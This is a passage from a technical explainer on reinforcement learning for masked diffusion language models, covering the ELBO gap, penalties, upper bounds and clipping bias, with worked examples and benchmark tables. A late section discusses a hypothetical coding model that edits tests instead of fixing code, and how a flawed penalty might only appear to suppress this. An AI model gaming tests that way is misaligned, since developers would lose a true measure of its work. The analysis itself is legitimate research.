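| "morning", both positions masked | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| "good", once "morning" is in place | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The true gradient gives the most weight to starting with "good", while the ELBO's gradient gives the most weight to starting with "morning", which the model does in only a fifth of the cases where it writes this text. A decoder that fills the most confident position first would usually start with "good" and seldom use the last two predictions.

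A small step of size $\eta$ along the ELBO gradient raises the surrogate's logarithm by $0.295\,\eta$. The true log-probability rises by $0.205\,\eta$, and the gap narrows by the remaining $0.090\,\eta$, so about 30 per cent of the apparent improvement comes from narrowing the gap. A step of the same length along the true gradient would raise the true log-probability by about a quarter more. If the answer had a negative advantage, the surrogate's logarithm and the true log-probability would both fall, and the same 30 per cent of the surrogate's change would come from widening the gap.

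### Which outputs depend on filling order

For longer texts, the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the random orders that the ELBO assumes to the orders in which the model would actually have produced the text. In the example, these are 50:50 and 80:20, and the divergence is

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{0.8}+\tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{0.2}\approx0.22.$$

A perfectly trained network would have no gap. Mohamud, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion*, repeat an argument from earlier work that different filling orders are different ways of factorising the same joint distribution. A perfect network would therefore produce the same distribution in any order, and order matters only because real networks make errors.

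How much the order of filling matters varies a good deal by task. Mohamud and colleagues trained a small network of 6 million parameters on Sudoku, froze it, and changed only the rule for choosing which cells to fill next. The network solved 7.33 per cent of the puzzles in random order, 18.71 per cent when it filled the cells with the highest confidence first, and 91.53 per cent when it chose the cells where the most likely digit led the second most likely by the most. It solved all of them when the order was chosen with knowledge of the solution. On 3-SAT, where the network must find true and false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, the results ranged only from 86.87 to 93.90 per cent.

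These accuracies indicate order-dependence but don't measure the gap. The network also had only 20 steps per Sudoku, so it probably filled several cells at once, which causes separate errors. Still, the spread suggests gaps can be large in tasks where one part of the answer becomes predictable only after the network has filled in another.

### Why training loosens the bound

In *DiPOD*, Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning itself opens the gap. They start from an idealised, perfectly trained model, whose gap is zero. This is the smallest possible gap, so its gradient is also zero, and the ELBO's gradient equals the true one. Updates are therefore reliable at first, but nothing in them keeps the gap at zero. The ELBO drifts away from the log-probability, which causes its gradient to drift away from the true gradient. They call this "double drift".

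Even an exact gradient step can start the drift. Suppose a model writes two tokens, each A or B, and every prediction has probability 0.5, so that order makes no difference. Now reward the output AA. Four predictions take part in writing AA, and the update raises all four to 0.6:

- A in first position with both masked
- A in second position with both masked
- A in first position when the second is A
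- A in second position when the first is A

The gap for AA stays at zero, because both orders now give 0.36. But rewarding AA has made the network slightly inconsistent about AB. From left to right, AB has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. From right to left, it has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, because the update did not change the prediction of the first token when the second is B.

Jiang and colleagues also bound the damage. If an update simply multiplies each output's ELBO gradient by its advantage, its average differs from the true policy gradient by at most

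$$A_{\max}\sqrt{2L\,\bar D},$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage, $\bar D$ is the average gap over the model's own outputs, and $L$ limits how fast the gap's gradient can change. The square root means that a small gap can go with a noticeable error in the gradient. In the two-order example, a gap of only 0.01 still corresponds to true weights of 0.57 and 0.43, where the ELBO uses 0.50 and 0.50. Cutting the gap to a hundredth of its size reduces the limit on the error only to a tenth.

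Jiang and colleagues trained a two-token model of this kind to observe the drift directly. The model has six parameters and four possible outputs, so they could calculate the gap exactly. They set the rewards for AA, AB, BA and BB to 0.8, 1, 0.7 and 1, and took 1,500 steps with exactly computed surrogate gradients, so sampling noise could not explain the drift.

One experiment compared FPO, which replaces the log-probability with the ELBO everywhere, with the method from *SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025), which uses the ELBO for rewarded outputs but an upper bound for penalised ones. The gap began at zero in both runs. It grew substantially under FPO and less under SPG, though still enough to matter.

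### The added ELBO term

In *DiPOD*, Jiang and colleagues call a gradient estimator adequate if it equals $A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ whenever the ELBO of $y$ equals its true log-probability. FPO and SPG both satisfy this condition in their ideal form. The condition is weak because it doesn't constrain the estimator when there is a gap between the ELBO and the log-probability, so the method has to keep the gap closed by other means.

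In its full form, DiPOD alternates between self-distillation and ordinary reward-driven steps. In the first phase, the current model generates outputs, and training maximises their average ELBO without regard to reward. This average equals the average log-probability minus the average gap. The average log-probability is highest when the model's output distribution stays unchanged, and the gap is at best zero, so the ideal solution closes the gap without changing the model's behaviour.

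Jiang and colleagues prove that self-distillation followed by a sufficiently small policy step raises the expected reward, provided that the distillation preserves the model's output distribution and comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible ELBO. The guarantee does not apply when the true gradient is already of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ or smaller. The proof also assumes that the network can represent its current output distribution with no gap, which nobody has established for a large language model partway through training.

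Running self-distillation to completion before each update would take too much computation. The practical version adds one term to every step:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[g_\theta(y_i)+\beta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\big],$$

where $g_\theta$ is the original method's estimate for one output and $m$ is the number of outputs. In FPO, leaving clipping aside, this changes an output's effective weight from $A_i$ to $A_i+\beta$. At $\beta=0.05$, a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.50 receives a weight of −0.45.

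Adding the same amount to every advantage seems to favour bad answers along with good ones. With exact log-probabilities it would make no difference on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline makes none: the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the model's own outputs is zero. With the ELBO, something remains:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla\mathcal{L}_\theta]=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla D_\theta].$$

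On average, then, the added term only narrows the gap. Subtracting a baseline from the rewards is harmless with exact probabilities, but the same equation shows that subtracting a positive baseline $b$ adds $b\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla D_\theta]$ to an ELBO-based update, which pushes the gap wider.

The cancellation holds only when the model generates the outputs in random order. The language-model experiments followed SPG's setup, in which a confidence-based decoder generates the training outputs. In those experiments, the added term probably also trains the random-order model to imitate that decoder.

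### What the extra term achieved

Jiang and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B on four tasks with 256-token outputs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, without worked examples in the prompt.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 32.4 | 16.8 | 6.7 |
| FPO | 81.50 | 36.60 | 12.50 | 6.88 |
| FPO with DiPOD | 83.24 | 37.00 | 75.39 | 25.78 |
| SPG | 84.23 | 37.80 | 51.95 | 25.12 |
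| SPG with DiPOD | 84.91 | 40.00 | 80.08 | 97.56 |

On Countdown, FPO left the model worse than it was before training, and the added term raised its score from 12.50 to 75.39 per cent. On Sudoku, the term raised SPG's score from 25.12 to 97.56 per cent. The gains on the two mathematics sets were small. This pattern fits the idea that puzzles depend more on filling order than mathematics does, but Jiang and colleagues suspect that the fixed output length limited the gains in mathematics by leaving too little room for long chains of reasoning.

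The size of the improvements is less certain than it appears in the table. Jiang and colleagues report that results can differ substantially between random seeds, and they used the seed from the SPG code for every comparison. Sudoku runs tended to settle near 25, 40 or 100 per cent. A jump from 25 to 98 per cent may therefore mean that one run reached a different plateau, and a single pair of runs can't show how often the extra term causes this.

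At other output lengths, however, adding DiPOD to SPG lowered accuracy on the puzzles. At 128 tokens, Countdown fell from 68.80 to 44.53 per cent and Sudoku from 44.40 to 25.02. At 512 tokens, Countdown fell from 70.30 to 55.47 and Sudoku from 40.62 to 36.42. On GSM8K the term helped at both lengths, and on MATH-500 it helped at 128 tokens and made almost no difference at 512. If the term works by keeping the gap small, it is hard to see why it should help with puzzles only at the middle length.

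DiPOD's measured gain also depends on which SPG baseline is used. Wang and colleagues reported 70.7 per cent for SPG on Countdown at 256 tokens, well above the 51.95 in the later comparison. They reported 86.1 on GSM8K and 40.0 on MATH-500. Compared with those figures, DiPOD is about nine points better on Countdown, no better on MATH-500, and slightly worse on GSM8K. Part of the difference between the SPG figures may come from the choice of checkpoint, since Wang and colleagues reported the one with the highest average test accuracy across the three lengths. On Sudoku they put three worked examples in the prompt and reached 94.0 per cent. Jiang and colleagues found that SPG already solves nearly every puzzle in that setting, and that DiPOD only reaches that level faster.

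They also varied $\beta$ on Countdown with a fixed seed. Accuracy stayed between 52 and 56 per cent for values up to 0.03, rose to 80.08 at 0.05, was 71.09 at 0.06, and fell to 52.73 at 0.07. Three neighbouring settings (0.05, 0.055 and 0.06) did well, so the peak is unlikely to be a single lucky run. But the peak is narrow, and a developer would have to search for it on a new task.

A separate experiment on robot control avoids some of these problems. Jiang and colleagues trained simulated humanoid robots to copy recorded movements, starting from random parameters, and applied self-distillation only once, before any reward training. The self-distillation took about a minute and a half of a four-hour run. Rewards then rose faster than without it on all six movements. The result supports the claim that a tight bound at the start helps, but the experiment didn't test whether the bound loosens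 later.

### The dispute over tightness

Other developers who train with the ELBO see no need for such a correction. Ou and colleagues consider the bound tight and point to earlier work that used it successfully to measure perplexity and to train on human preferences. In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) go further and call the bound's bias negligible for a well-trained model that generates in infinitesimally small steps. They cite three works on diffusion, two of which mainly concern images.

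That argument only partly carries over to text. With infinitesimal steps, a masked diffusion model fills one token at a time, which removes the errors caused by filling several at once, but "Good morning" still has a gap of 0.22 when filled this way. Whether the gap is negligible therefore depends entirely on how consistent training has made the network across filling orders. *DiPOD* accepts that this consistency may be good at the start, so the disagreement is mostly about what happens later, during reinforcement learning.

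The gap should also matter less in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. They trained for one pass over 350,000 fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, comparing each answer's ELBO under the current model with its ELBO under a reference model, so any part of the gap common to both models cancels. They measured how noisy the ELBO estimates were and how the finished model scored on benchmarks. GSM8K accuracy rose from 78.6 to 83.3 per cent, which is good evidence that training with the ELBO can work. But a benchmark score can improve even when the gradient is only roughly right, just as the ELBO step in the "good morning" example still raised the true probability.

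Benchmark results count against the stronger reading of double drift, which holds that ELBO-based training eventually breaks down. Ou and colleagues used the ELBO for both rewarded and penalised answers, and their LLaDA model scored 81.0 per cent on Countdown and averaged 86.0 on Sudoku. Wang and colleagues tested a version of SPG that used the ELBO for penalties too, in place of the full method's upper bound. This version did not collapse, though its averages of 67.1 per cent on Countdown and 82.4 on Sudoku were below the full method's 69.9 and 90.0.

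FPO's failure on the same tasks may then have another cause. Jiang and colleagues implemented it by replacing the log-likelihoods in d1 with ELBOs and leaving d1's settings unchanged. If they also kept d1's separate ratio for each token, FPO split the ELBO into token shares, as Ou and colleagues did in the Sudoku run that collapsed. The added term might have rescued FPO by closing the gap or by softening every penalty a little, and the accuracy figures aren't enough to tell which.

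There is no measurement of the gap in a language model as reinforcement learning proceeds. *DiPOD* measures the gap only in the model with four outputs, and its language-model experiments record rewards and accuracy. Turok and colleagues ran their exact replay on LLaDA-8B before this kind of training. Their result also includes the effect of the decoder and doesn't show the direction of the gap's gradient.

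The measurement is feasible for short answers. A 12-token answer can be filled in 479 million orders, but these pass through only 4,096 distinct partial texts, and the network needs to score each of them just once. Repeating this on checkpoints saved during training would show whether the gap grows, on which answers, and how far the ELBO's gradient differs in direction from the true gradient.

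## Why penalties are harder to apply than rewards

The ELBO is never greater than the true log-probability. If training raises an answer's ELBO above its true log-probability before the update, the answer must have become more probable. Lowering the ELBO does not guarantee that the answer becomes less probable, because a lower bound does not limit how high the true log-probability can be. The true log-probability may fall, stay the same or rise.

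In the earlier two-token example, "hello there" had probability 0.20 in either filling order. Suppose it receives a penalty, and training moves its left-to-right probability to 0.40 and its right-to-left probability to 0.03. The ELBO falls from −1.61 to −2.21, but the true probability rises from 0.200 to 0.215. The software computes an importance ratio of 0.55 when the true ratio is 1.075. Because 0.55 is below the usual limit of 0.8, clipping removes the greeting's gradient, so further updates on this batch don't penalise it.

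A single small step on this greeting alone would not do that. Its two orders start out equally likely, so the ELBO's gradient matches the true gradient and both probabilities fall. Updates on other outputs have to contribute. For example, rewarding "hello again" makes "hello" a more likely first word, which can raise the left-to-right probability of "hello there" while the penalty lowers the probability of the other order.

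### How penalties widen the gap

At any single step, the ELBO's gradient is equally inaccurate for rewards and penalties, since only the sign differs. The asymmetry develops over repeated steps. In the "good morning" example, where the two orders have probabilities 0.40 and 0.10, a small penalty of step size $\eta$ lowers the log probability of the first order by $0.145\,\eta$ and that of the second by $0.445\,\eta$. Because the less likely order loses log probability faster, the ratio between the two probabilities grows and the next gradient is less accurate. A reward shrinks the ratio, which makes the next gradient more accurate.

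A penalty can also keep lowering the ELBO without limit, whereas a reward can't raise it above zero. If the right-to-left probability of "hello there" drops from 0.03 to 0.0003, the ELBO falls by another 2.30, while the true probability only falls from 0.215 back to 0.200. Wang and colleagues point out that the ELBO reaches minus infinity if even one of its predictions has probability zero, however likely the others are. Jiang and colleagues call it "cheating" to lower the ELBO by widening the gap, because this makes the model less consistent without reliably making the bad output rarer.

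Methods that score the recorded path, such as the one by Raajesh and colleagues, avoid this problem because they apply the penalty to the order the decoder actually used.

### An upper bound for penalised outputs

SPG, the method of Wang and colleagues, keeps the ELBO for answers with positive advantages and uses an evidence upper bound, or EUBO, for those with negative advantages. With $\mathcal{U}_\theta$ for the upper bound, it maximises

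$$\frac1G\Big[\sum_{i:\,A_i\ge0}A_i\,\mathcal{L}_\theta(y_i\mid x)+\sum_{i:\,A_i<0}A_i\,\mathcal{U}_\theta(y_i\mid x)\Big].$$

Multiplying a negative advantage by an overestimated log-probability gives a product that is too low. Both sums are therefore lower than they would be with the true log-probabilities, so the whole expression is a lower bound on the intended objective.

The upper bound comes from an inequality based on the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. For two equally likely filling orders with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, it is

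$$\log\pi\ \le\ \frac1\beta\log\frac{p_1^\beta+p_2^\beta}{2},\qquad\beta\ge1.$$

Here $\beta$ is a setting of the bound, unrelated to the KL coefficient. At $\beta=1$ the bound equals the true log-probability, and larger values give more weight to the likelier order. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the right-hand side becomes the ELBO. For "hello there", the values converted back to probabilities are:

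| | ELBO | True probability | Upper bound, $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| After the update | 0.110 | 0.215 | 0.284 |

The upper bound rises, so a penalty based on it would have opposed this change.

For long texts, the exact bound requires an average over whole paths inside one logarithm, which is impractical to compute. Wang and colleagues derive a version that treats each token separately:

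$$\tilde{\mathcal{U}}_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac1\beta\sum_i\log\mathbb{E}_{t,\,y_t}\Big[\frac1t\,\mathbf 1[y_t^i=\text{mask}]\;p_\theta(y^i\mid y_t,x)^\beta\Big].$$

This differs from the ELBO mainly in that the logarithm is outside the average. Its gradient therefore gives more weight to predictions in which the network is confident. The table adds its weights to the earlier comparison of gradients for "good morning":

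| Prediction | True | ELBO | SPG's EUBO, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good", both positions masked | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "morning", once "good" is in place | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| "morning", both positions masked | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| "good", once "morning" is in place | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The EUBO corrects the weights for "morning" but still divides the push on "good" equally between the orders. For steps of equal length, a penalty along the EUBO's gradient lowers the true log-probability about 11 per cent more than a penalty along the ELBO's gradient does. A penalty along the true gradient lowers it about 25 per cent more than the ELBO's does.

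### What remains of the guarantee

The formula for $\tilde{\mathcal{U}}$ leaves out a constant from the derivation. The constant doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so the gradient is the same without it, but the formula is no longer always an upper bound. For example, if the network gave "good" a probability of 0.8 at the start and 0.2 after "morning", the true probability of "good morning" would be 0.34, but the formula with $\beta=1$ would give 0.25.

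Restoring the constant makes the bound valid but too loose to be useful. For two tokens, 100 evenly spaced masking steps and $\beta=1$, the constant is $4\log100\approx18.4$, whereas a log-probability never exceeds zero. The constant disappears only when $\beta$ is at least the number of tokens, and Wang and colleagues used values from 1 to 2 for 256-token answers. The practical case for their EUBO therefore depends on the direction of its gradient.

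Estimating the bound adds another error. The logarithm of an average over a few samples is too low on average, and SPG uses only two random maskings per answer. If only one of them hides a particular token, the average has a single non-zero term and the gradient of its logarithm is that of an ordinary log-probability, so the extra weight on confident predictions disappears for that token. Wang and colleagues also tried a looser bound that they could estimate without bias, but at $\beta=1$ it reduced average accuracy on Countdown from 66.4 to 57.9 per cent.

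Wang and colleagues prefer to penalise an answer with an equal mixture of the EUBO and the ELBO. The ELBO is easier to estimate and keeps some pressure on unlikely predictions, where the EUBO applies almost none. They prove that the best mixing proportion gives a less noisy gradient than either bound alone, though their main experiments fix the proportion at one half. Mixing in a lower bound removes any remaining guarantee that the result is an upper bound.

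### How much the upper bound helps

With 256-token answers, SPG beat the best earlier method in the comparison by 3.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 2.6 on MATH-500, 18.4 on Countdown and 27.0 on Sudoku. Part of this gain comes from block-wise masking, which makes the partial texts used in scoring more like those that occur during generation. A narrower comparison changes only the treatment of penalised answers. Its figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over three answer lengths.

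| Penalty | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| EUBO | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Mixture | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Adding an ELBO penalty raised scores by 3.5 to 21.6 points, and replacing it with the mixture added another 1.0 to 7.6, so most of the gain came from the theoretically flawed penalty. On Sudoku, the ELBO run improved quickly and then levelled off early. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to penalties that lower the bound without lowering the true probability, but they didn't measure the true probability.

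Some of the smaller differences may arise because Wang and colleagues chose $\beta$ for each task by test accuracy, while the ELBO has no equivalent setting to tune. On Sudoku, the EUBO alone scored 86.1 per cent at $\beta=1$, but 37.7 at 1.5 and 29.3 at 2.

Using the EUBO for rewarded answers as well gives better evidence for the asymmetry. When Wang and colleagues did this, average accuracy on Countdown fell from 69.3 to 48.5 per cent, although MATH-500 hardly changed. But the best Countdown result with a pure EUBO-style penalty was 71.5 per cent, at $\beta=0.5$, where the theory doesn't provide an upper bound. The same setting reached only 58.5 per cent on Sudoku. How the gradient distributes the penalty seems to matter more than whether the formula is a valid bound.

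### Wrong steps under a valid bound

Jiang and colleagues object that a bound on the objective doesn't guarantee that each gradient step points the right way. For example, "hello there" might have a probability of 0.40 under one order and 0.03 under the other. Its true probability is the average, 0.215, and its exact upper bound at $\beta=2$ corresponds to 0.284. If a penalty moves both order probabilities to 0.22, the bound falls to 0.22 because its gap from the true probability closes, even though the true probability rises to 0.22.

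The upper bound still has an advantage here. An output's true probability can't exceed it, so continued penalties must eventually lower that probability, provided the bound is exact, which SPG's practical version is not. Jiang and colleagues add an ELBO term to try to keep the gaps small, so that the choice of bound matters less.

A separate difficulty is knowing when a penalty has done enough. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models*, replace the fixed advantage with

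$$w_i=A_i-\lambda\,\hat\delta_i,$$

where $\hat\delta_i$ is the change in the answer's ELBO per token since the reference model, minus the group's average change, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\lambda=1$ and an advantage of −0.5, the penalty weakens as the relative score falls, stops at −0.5 and reverses below that. This prevents an endless push on the ELBO, and Yu and colleagues report especially strong gains on planning tasks. But the correction relies on the ELBO to judge progress. After the misdirected update to "hello there", the score is 0.30 lower per token. If the group's average change is zero, the weight shrinks from −0.5 to −0.2, although the greeting has become more common.

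### Weights that are never negative

Exponential weighting avoids penalties altogether. Tang and colleagues, in *wd1*, start from the distribution that best balances reward against staying close to the old model. In that distribution, each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to $\exp(\psi A)$, where $\psi$ controls the strength. Training a model to imitate it gives every sampled answer a positive weight:

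$$w_i^+=\frac{\exp(\psi A_i)}{\sum_j\exp(\psi A_j)}.$$

Because all the weights are positive, training aims only to raise likelihoods. If the surrogate is the ELBO, this avoids the problem of lowering a lower bound.

The drawback is that the model learns little from bad answers, or learns the wrong thing. With $\psi=1$, an answer with an advantage of −2 has about 1/55 the weight of one with +2. When advantages are smaller, bad answers keep substantial positive weights. In the earlier group of two correct and two wrong answers, with advantages of ±0.5, each correct answer has a weight of 0.37 and each wrong one 0.13. If every answer fails equally, all receive the same positive weight and training reinforces the failures.

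In theory, because probabilities must sum to one, raising the probability of good answers more than that of bad ones should eventually make the bad ones unlikely. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization*, which introduces a method called DMPO, explains why this fails with small groups of sampled answers. The update raises the probability of every sampled answer, good or bad, at the expense of unsampled answers, some of which may be better.

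*wd1* adds an explicit penalty by subtracting a second set of weights, $w_i^-$, calculated in the same way with the signs of the advantages reversed. The net weights in the four-answer group become +0.23 and −0.23, and a group with equal rewards contributes nothing. Tang and colleagues tested the effect on LLaDA-8B with 256-token answers, using checkpoints from the first 5,000 training steps:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
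|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 32.4 | 19.5 | 6.7 |
| Positive weights only | 65.7 | 29.4 | 13.7 | 6.7 |
| With the penalty | 80.8 | 34.4 | 51.2 | 25.2 |

Training with *wd1*'s positive weights alone made the model worse on three of the four tasks. SPG without penalties did much better, averaging 45.5 per cent on Countdown against 17.5 for the untrained model. This may be because SPG gave bad answers no weight while *wd1*'s positive-only version reinforced them, but the two experiments also used different surrogates. Penalties alone didn't work either when Tang and colleagues tried them on Sudoku, where the reward fell sharply.

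*wd1*'s penalties have a different weakness. They use the mean-field estimate, so they can't target a faulty combination such as "The cat sleep".

DMPO subtracts a baseline from its positive weights. The simplest version subtracts 1 from weights that average 1, so below-average answers receive a penalty. On Sudoku with small batches, the reward rose with each of the three baselines tested but did not improve without one. Because DMPO uses the ELBO, subtracting a baseline brings back the asymmetry between rewards and penalties. DMPO still reached 80.9 per cent on Countdown and 63.8 per cent on Sudoku with 256-token answers, which is further evidence that ELBO penalties often work well enough to improve accuracy.

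### When the penalised output is an unwanted behaviour

These experiments penalised wrong answers to puzzles and mathematics problems, so applying their results to unwanted behaviour is an untested inference. Suppose a programming model sometimes edits the tests instead of fixing the code, and the reward function penalises this. If the penalty mostly widens the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood, the training record will show the ELBO of these outputs falling, but the model will keep producing them about as often.

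The benchmark experiments can also succeed with penalties that are only partly effective. Accuracy can rise a good deal because a wrong answer need only become less likely than a correct one, but a developer may want test-editing to become extremely rare. The ELBO is least informative for that purpose, since it can keep falling as the behaviour becomes less likely under filling orders that the model has almost stopped using, while the usual order still produces it.

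The result could also depend on the decoder. After the misdirected update, "hello there" has probability 0.215 under random-order decoding but 0.40, twice its original value, under left-to-right decoding. A behaviour that appears suppressed in one decoding mode might therefore be common in another.

Rare behaviours are also hard to penalise, because a penalty can act only on outputs that the model samples. If one output in a thousand edits the tests, only about 0.6 per cent of groups of six will contain such an output. GRPO also applies no penalty if all six outputs edit the tests and receive the same low reward.

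## How noise in the estimate becomes a preference

The errors described so far would remain even if the software computed each surrogate exactly. In practice, it estimates the ELBO from a few random maskings, so the same answer gets a different value each time. These estimates are correct on average, but the update can still be wrong on average because it exponentiates and clips them, and after either operation an overestimate and an equal underestimate no longer cancel out.

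### How many tokens to hide, and which

For each masking, the software randomly chooses how many tokens to hide and which ones. "Good morning" is short enough that we can list every outcome. Suppose the software hides one token or both with equal probability and doubles the log-probability when it hides only one.

| Hidden | Chance | Estimate of the ELBO |
|---|---|---|
| Both words | 1/2 | log 0.5 + log 0.2 = −2.30 |
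| "good" | 1/4 | 2 log 0.5 = −1.39 |
| "morning" | 1/4 | 2 log 0.8 = −0.45 |

The average is −1.61, the correct ELBO, but a single estimate can be off by more than 1. With $Z$ for the estimate from one masking and $t$ for the masking level, the law of total variance separates the two choices:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Z)=\operatorname{Var}_t\big(\mathbb{E}[Z\mid t]\big)+\mathbb{E}_t\big[\operatorname{Var}(Z\mid t)\big].$$

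The masking level contributes 0.48 here and the choice of tokens 0.11, so the level accounts for about four fifths of the variance.

Real text behaves similarly. Rojas, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured both parts of the variance on 1,000 samples of web text in *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization*, which introduces a method called GDPO. Most of the variance came from the masking level. A nearly complete text is easy to finish and a nearly blank one is hard, so the estimate depends heavily on how much of the text the software happens to mask.

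Very low masking rates are an exception. If the software hides each token independently with a tiny probability $t$, it usually hides nothing and the estimate is zero, but occasionally it hides one token and multiplies that token's log-probability by $1/t$. The variance at a given rate then grows like $1/t$, and its average over all rates is infinite unless the software sets a minimum rate. Rojas and colleagues saw the variance peak near a masking rate of zero. The contribution from low rates stays small in practice if the network can predict a single missing token almost with certainty. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem in LLaDA 1.5 by drawing the number of tokens to hide and then hiding exactly that many, as in the table.

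### From noise to bias

For each pair of answers in LLaDA 1.5's preference training, the software combines four ELBOs into a score $s$, which measures how much more the current model favours the preferred answer than the reference model does. The loss is $-\log\sigma(s)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and it falls as the score rises. Zhu and colleagues prove that using an unbiased but noisy estimate $\hat s$ shifts the average loss by at most

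$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\hat s)}\,\big]$$

and adds at most $4\,\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(\hat s)]$ to the variance that each pair contributes. Reducing the noise in the score therefore tightens the limits on both errors.

For example, let the true score be 2 and the estimate 1 or 3 with equal chance. The average loss is then 0.18 instead of 0.13, an error far below the limit of 1. The weight on the pair's gradient, $\sigma(-s)$, averages 0.158 instead of 0.119, so the noise makes training push about a third harder on a pair that the model already ranks correctly.

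An importance ratio has no upper limit, and noise in its logarithm raises its average. Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation 1 in the log-ratio multiplies the average ratio by $e^{1/2}\approx1.65$. Half the estimates are still too low, but the high ones are off by more on average. The factor is 1.13 for a standard deviation of 0.5 and 7.4 for a standard deviation of 2. Without clipping, outputs with noisy estimates would therefore receive too much weight on average, whether they are rewarded or penalised.

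Tang and colleagues make a related argument in *wd1*. If the log-probabilities under the current and old models can each be wrong by 0.5, their ratio can be wrong by a factor of 2.7 in the worst case. In *wd1*'s loss, which has no ratio, the error grows only in proportion to the error in the log-probability. In their GSM8K plot, averaging over more maskings would reduce the scatter of the ELBO ratios, but it can't remove the bias in d1's ratios. The plot shows a single example without summary statistics, so it doesn't establish how often the scatter or the bias changes an update.

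### When clipping meets noise

Clipping limits how much a high ratio can amplify a reward, but it also introduces a bias. For example, an answer whose probability hasn't changed has a true ratio of 1. If the noise in the log-ratio is equally likely to be +0.5 or −0.5, the software computes a ratio of 1.65 or 0.61, both of which fall outside clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2.

Clipping removes a token's gradient only if the token is rewarded and its probability ratio is above the upper limit, or if it is penalized and its ratio is below the lower limit. Any gradient that remains is multiplied by the ratio, as *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) derives for GRPO.

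| | Ratio reads 0.61 | Ratio reads 1.65 | Average multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded output | 0.61 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Penalised output | 0 | 1.65 | 0.82 |

Both averages should be 1. Noise alone has made penalties about 2.7 times as strong as rewards.

With exact gradients, a constant added to every weight cancels on average, so a uniform drift towards punishment would have no average effect, and only the difference between the weights of right and wrong answers matters. That difference shrinks to 36 per cent of its proper size for a question the model answers correctly a tenth of the time, but to 77 per cent for one it answers correctly nine times in ten. The model would therefore learn disproportionately from questions it can already answer.

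With partial credit, noise can also favour one strategy over another that gets the same average reward. Suppose a cautious approach always scores 0.5, while a bold one scores 1 or 0 with equal chance. If the group mean is 0.5, the cautious approach has an advantage of zero. The bold one has advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, which the multipliers turn into an average weight of −0.13, so the update makes the bold approach rarer.

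Differences in noise can even reverse the reward's verdict. Imagine an uncommon kind of solution with noise of ±0.5, while the estimates for all other answers are almost exact. Half of all answers to the question are right, but 70 per cent of this kind are. Exact ratios would give it an average weight of +0.20. With the noise, the weight is

$$0.7\times0.5\times0.303-0.3\times0.5\times0.824\approx-0.02,$$

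and a better-than-average solution becomes slightly rarer. It would have to be right 73 per cent of the time to break even.

These figures assume that the noise is large enough to cross both limits. At ±0.1, the readings are 0.90 and 1.11, so clipping removes neither and the asymmetry disappears. The figures also assume that the noise in the ratio is unrelated to the noise in the gradient, although the software may compute both from the same maskings. Finally, they assume that the true ratio is still 1, and the balance changes if it has moved.

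A systematic error can favour rewards instead. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) analyses image models that generate by flow matching, a continuous relative of masked diffusion. In these models, the log-ratio has a negative bias that varies between generation steps, so the ratios usually fall below 1 and rewarded samples rarely reach the upper clipping limit. The paper links this failure of clipping to reward hacking. The bias is specific to the models' Gaussian steps, but it shows that the direction of the asymmetry depends on the kind of error.

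*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) identifies a gap in the standard rule: the ratio has no upper limit for penalised outputs. A log-ratio error of +3 would make a penalty 20 times too strong. One possible repair is to use the ratio only to decide when to clip, not as a multiplier. In the worked case, rewards and penalties would then both have an average multiplier of 0.5. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this change on a 1.5-billion-parameter autoregressive model trained on GSM8K and found nearly identical performance. That model's log-probabilities were exact, so the experiment shows that the multiplier was unnecessary there, but it doesn't test whether removing it helps against noise.

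### Using the same masks for both models

The least compute-intensive way to reduce noise in the ratio is to score the current and old models on the same masked texts. Suppose that, when both words of "good morning" are masked, an update raises the probability of "good" from 0.5 to 0.6. The ELBO of "good morning" then rises by 0.09. If the software draws separate masks for the two models, the noise in the log-ratio has a standard deviation of about 1.0, more than ten times that rise. With shared masks, the log-ratio is 0.18 when both words are masked and 0 otherwise, so the standard deviation is 0.09.

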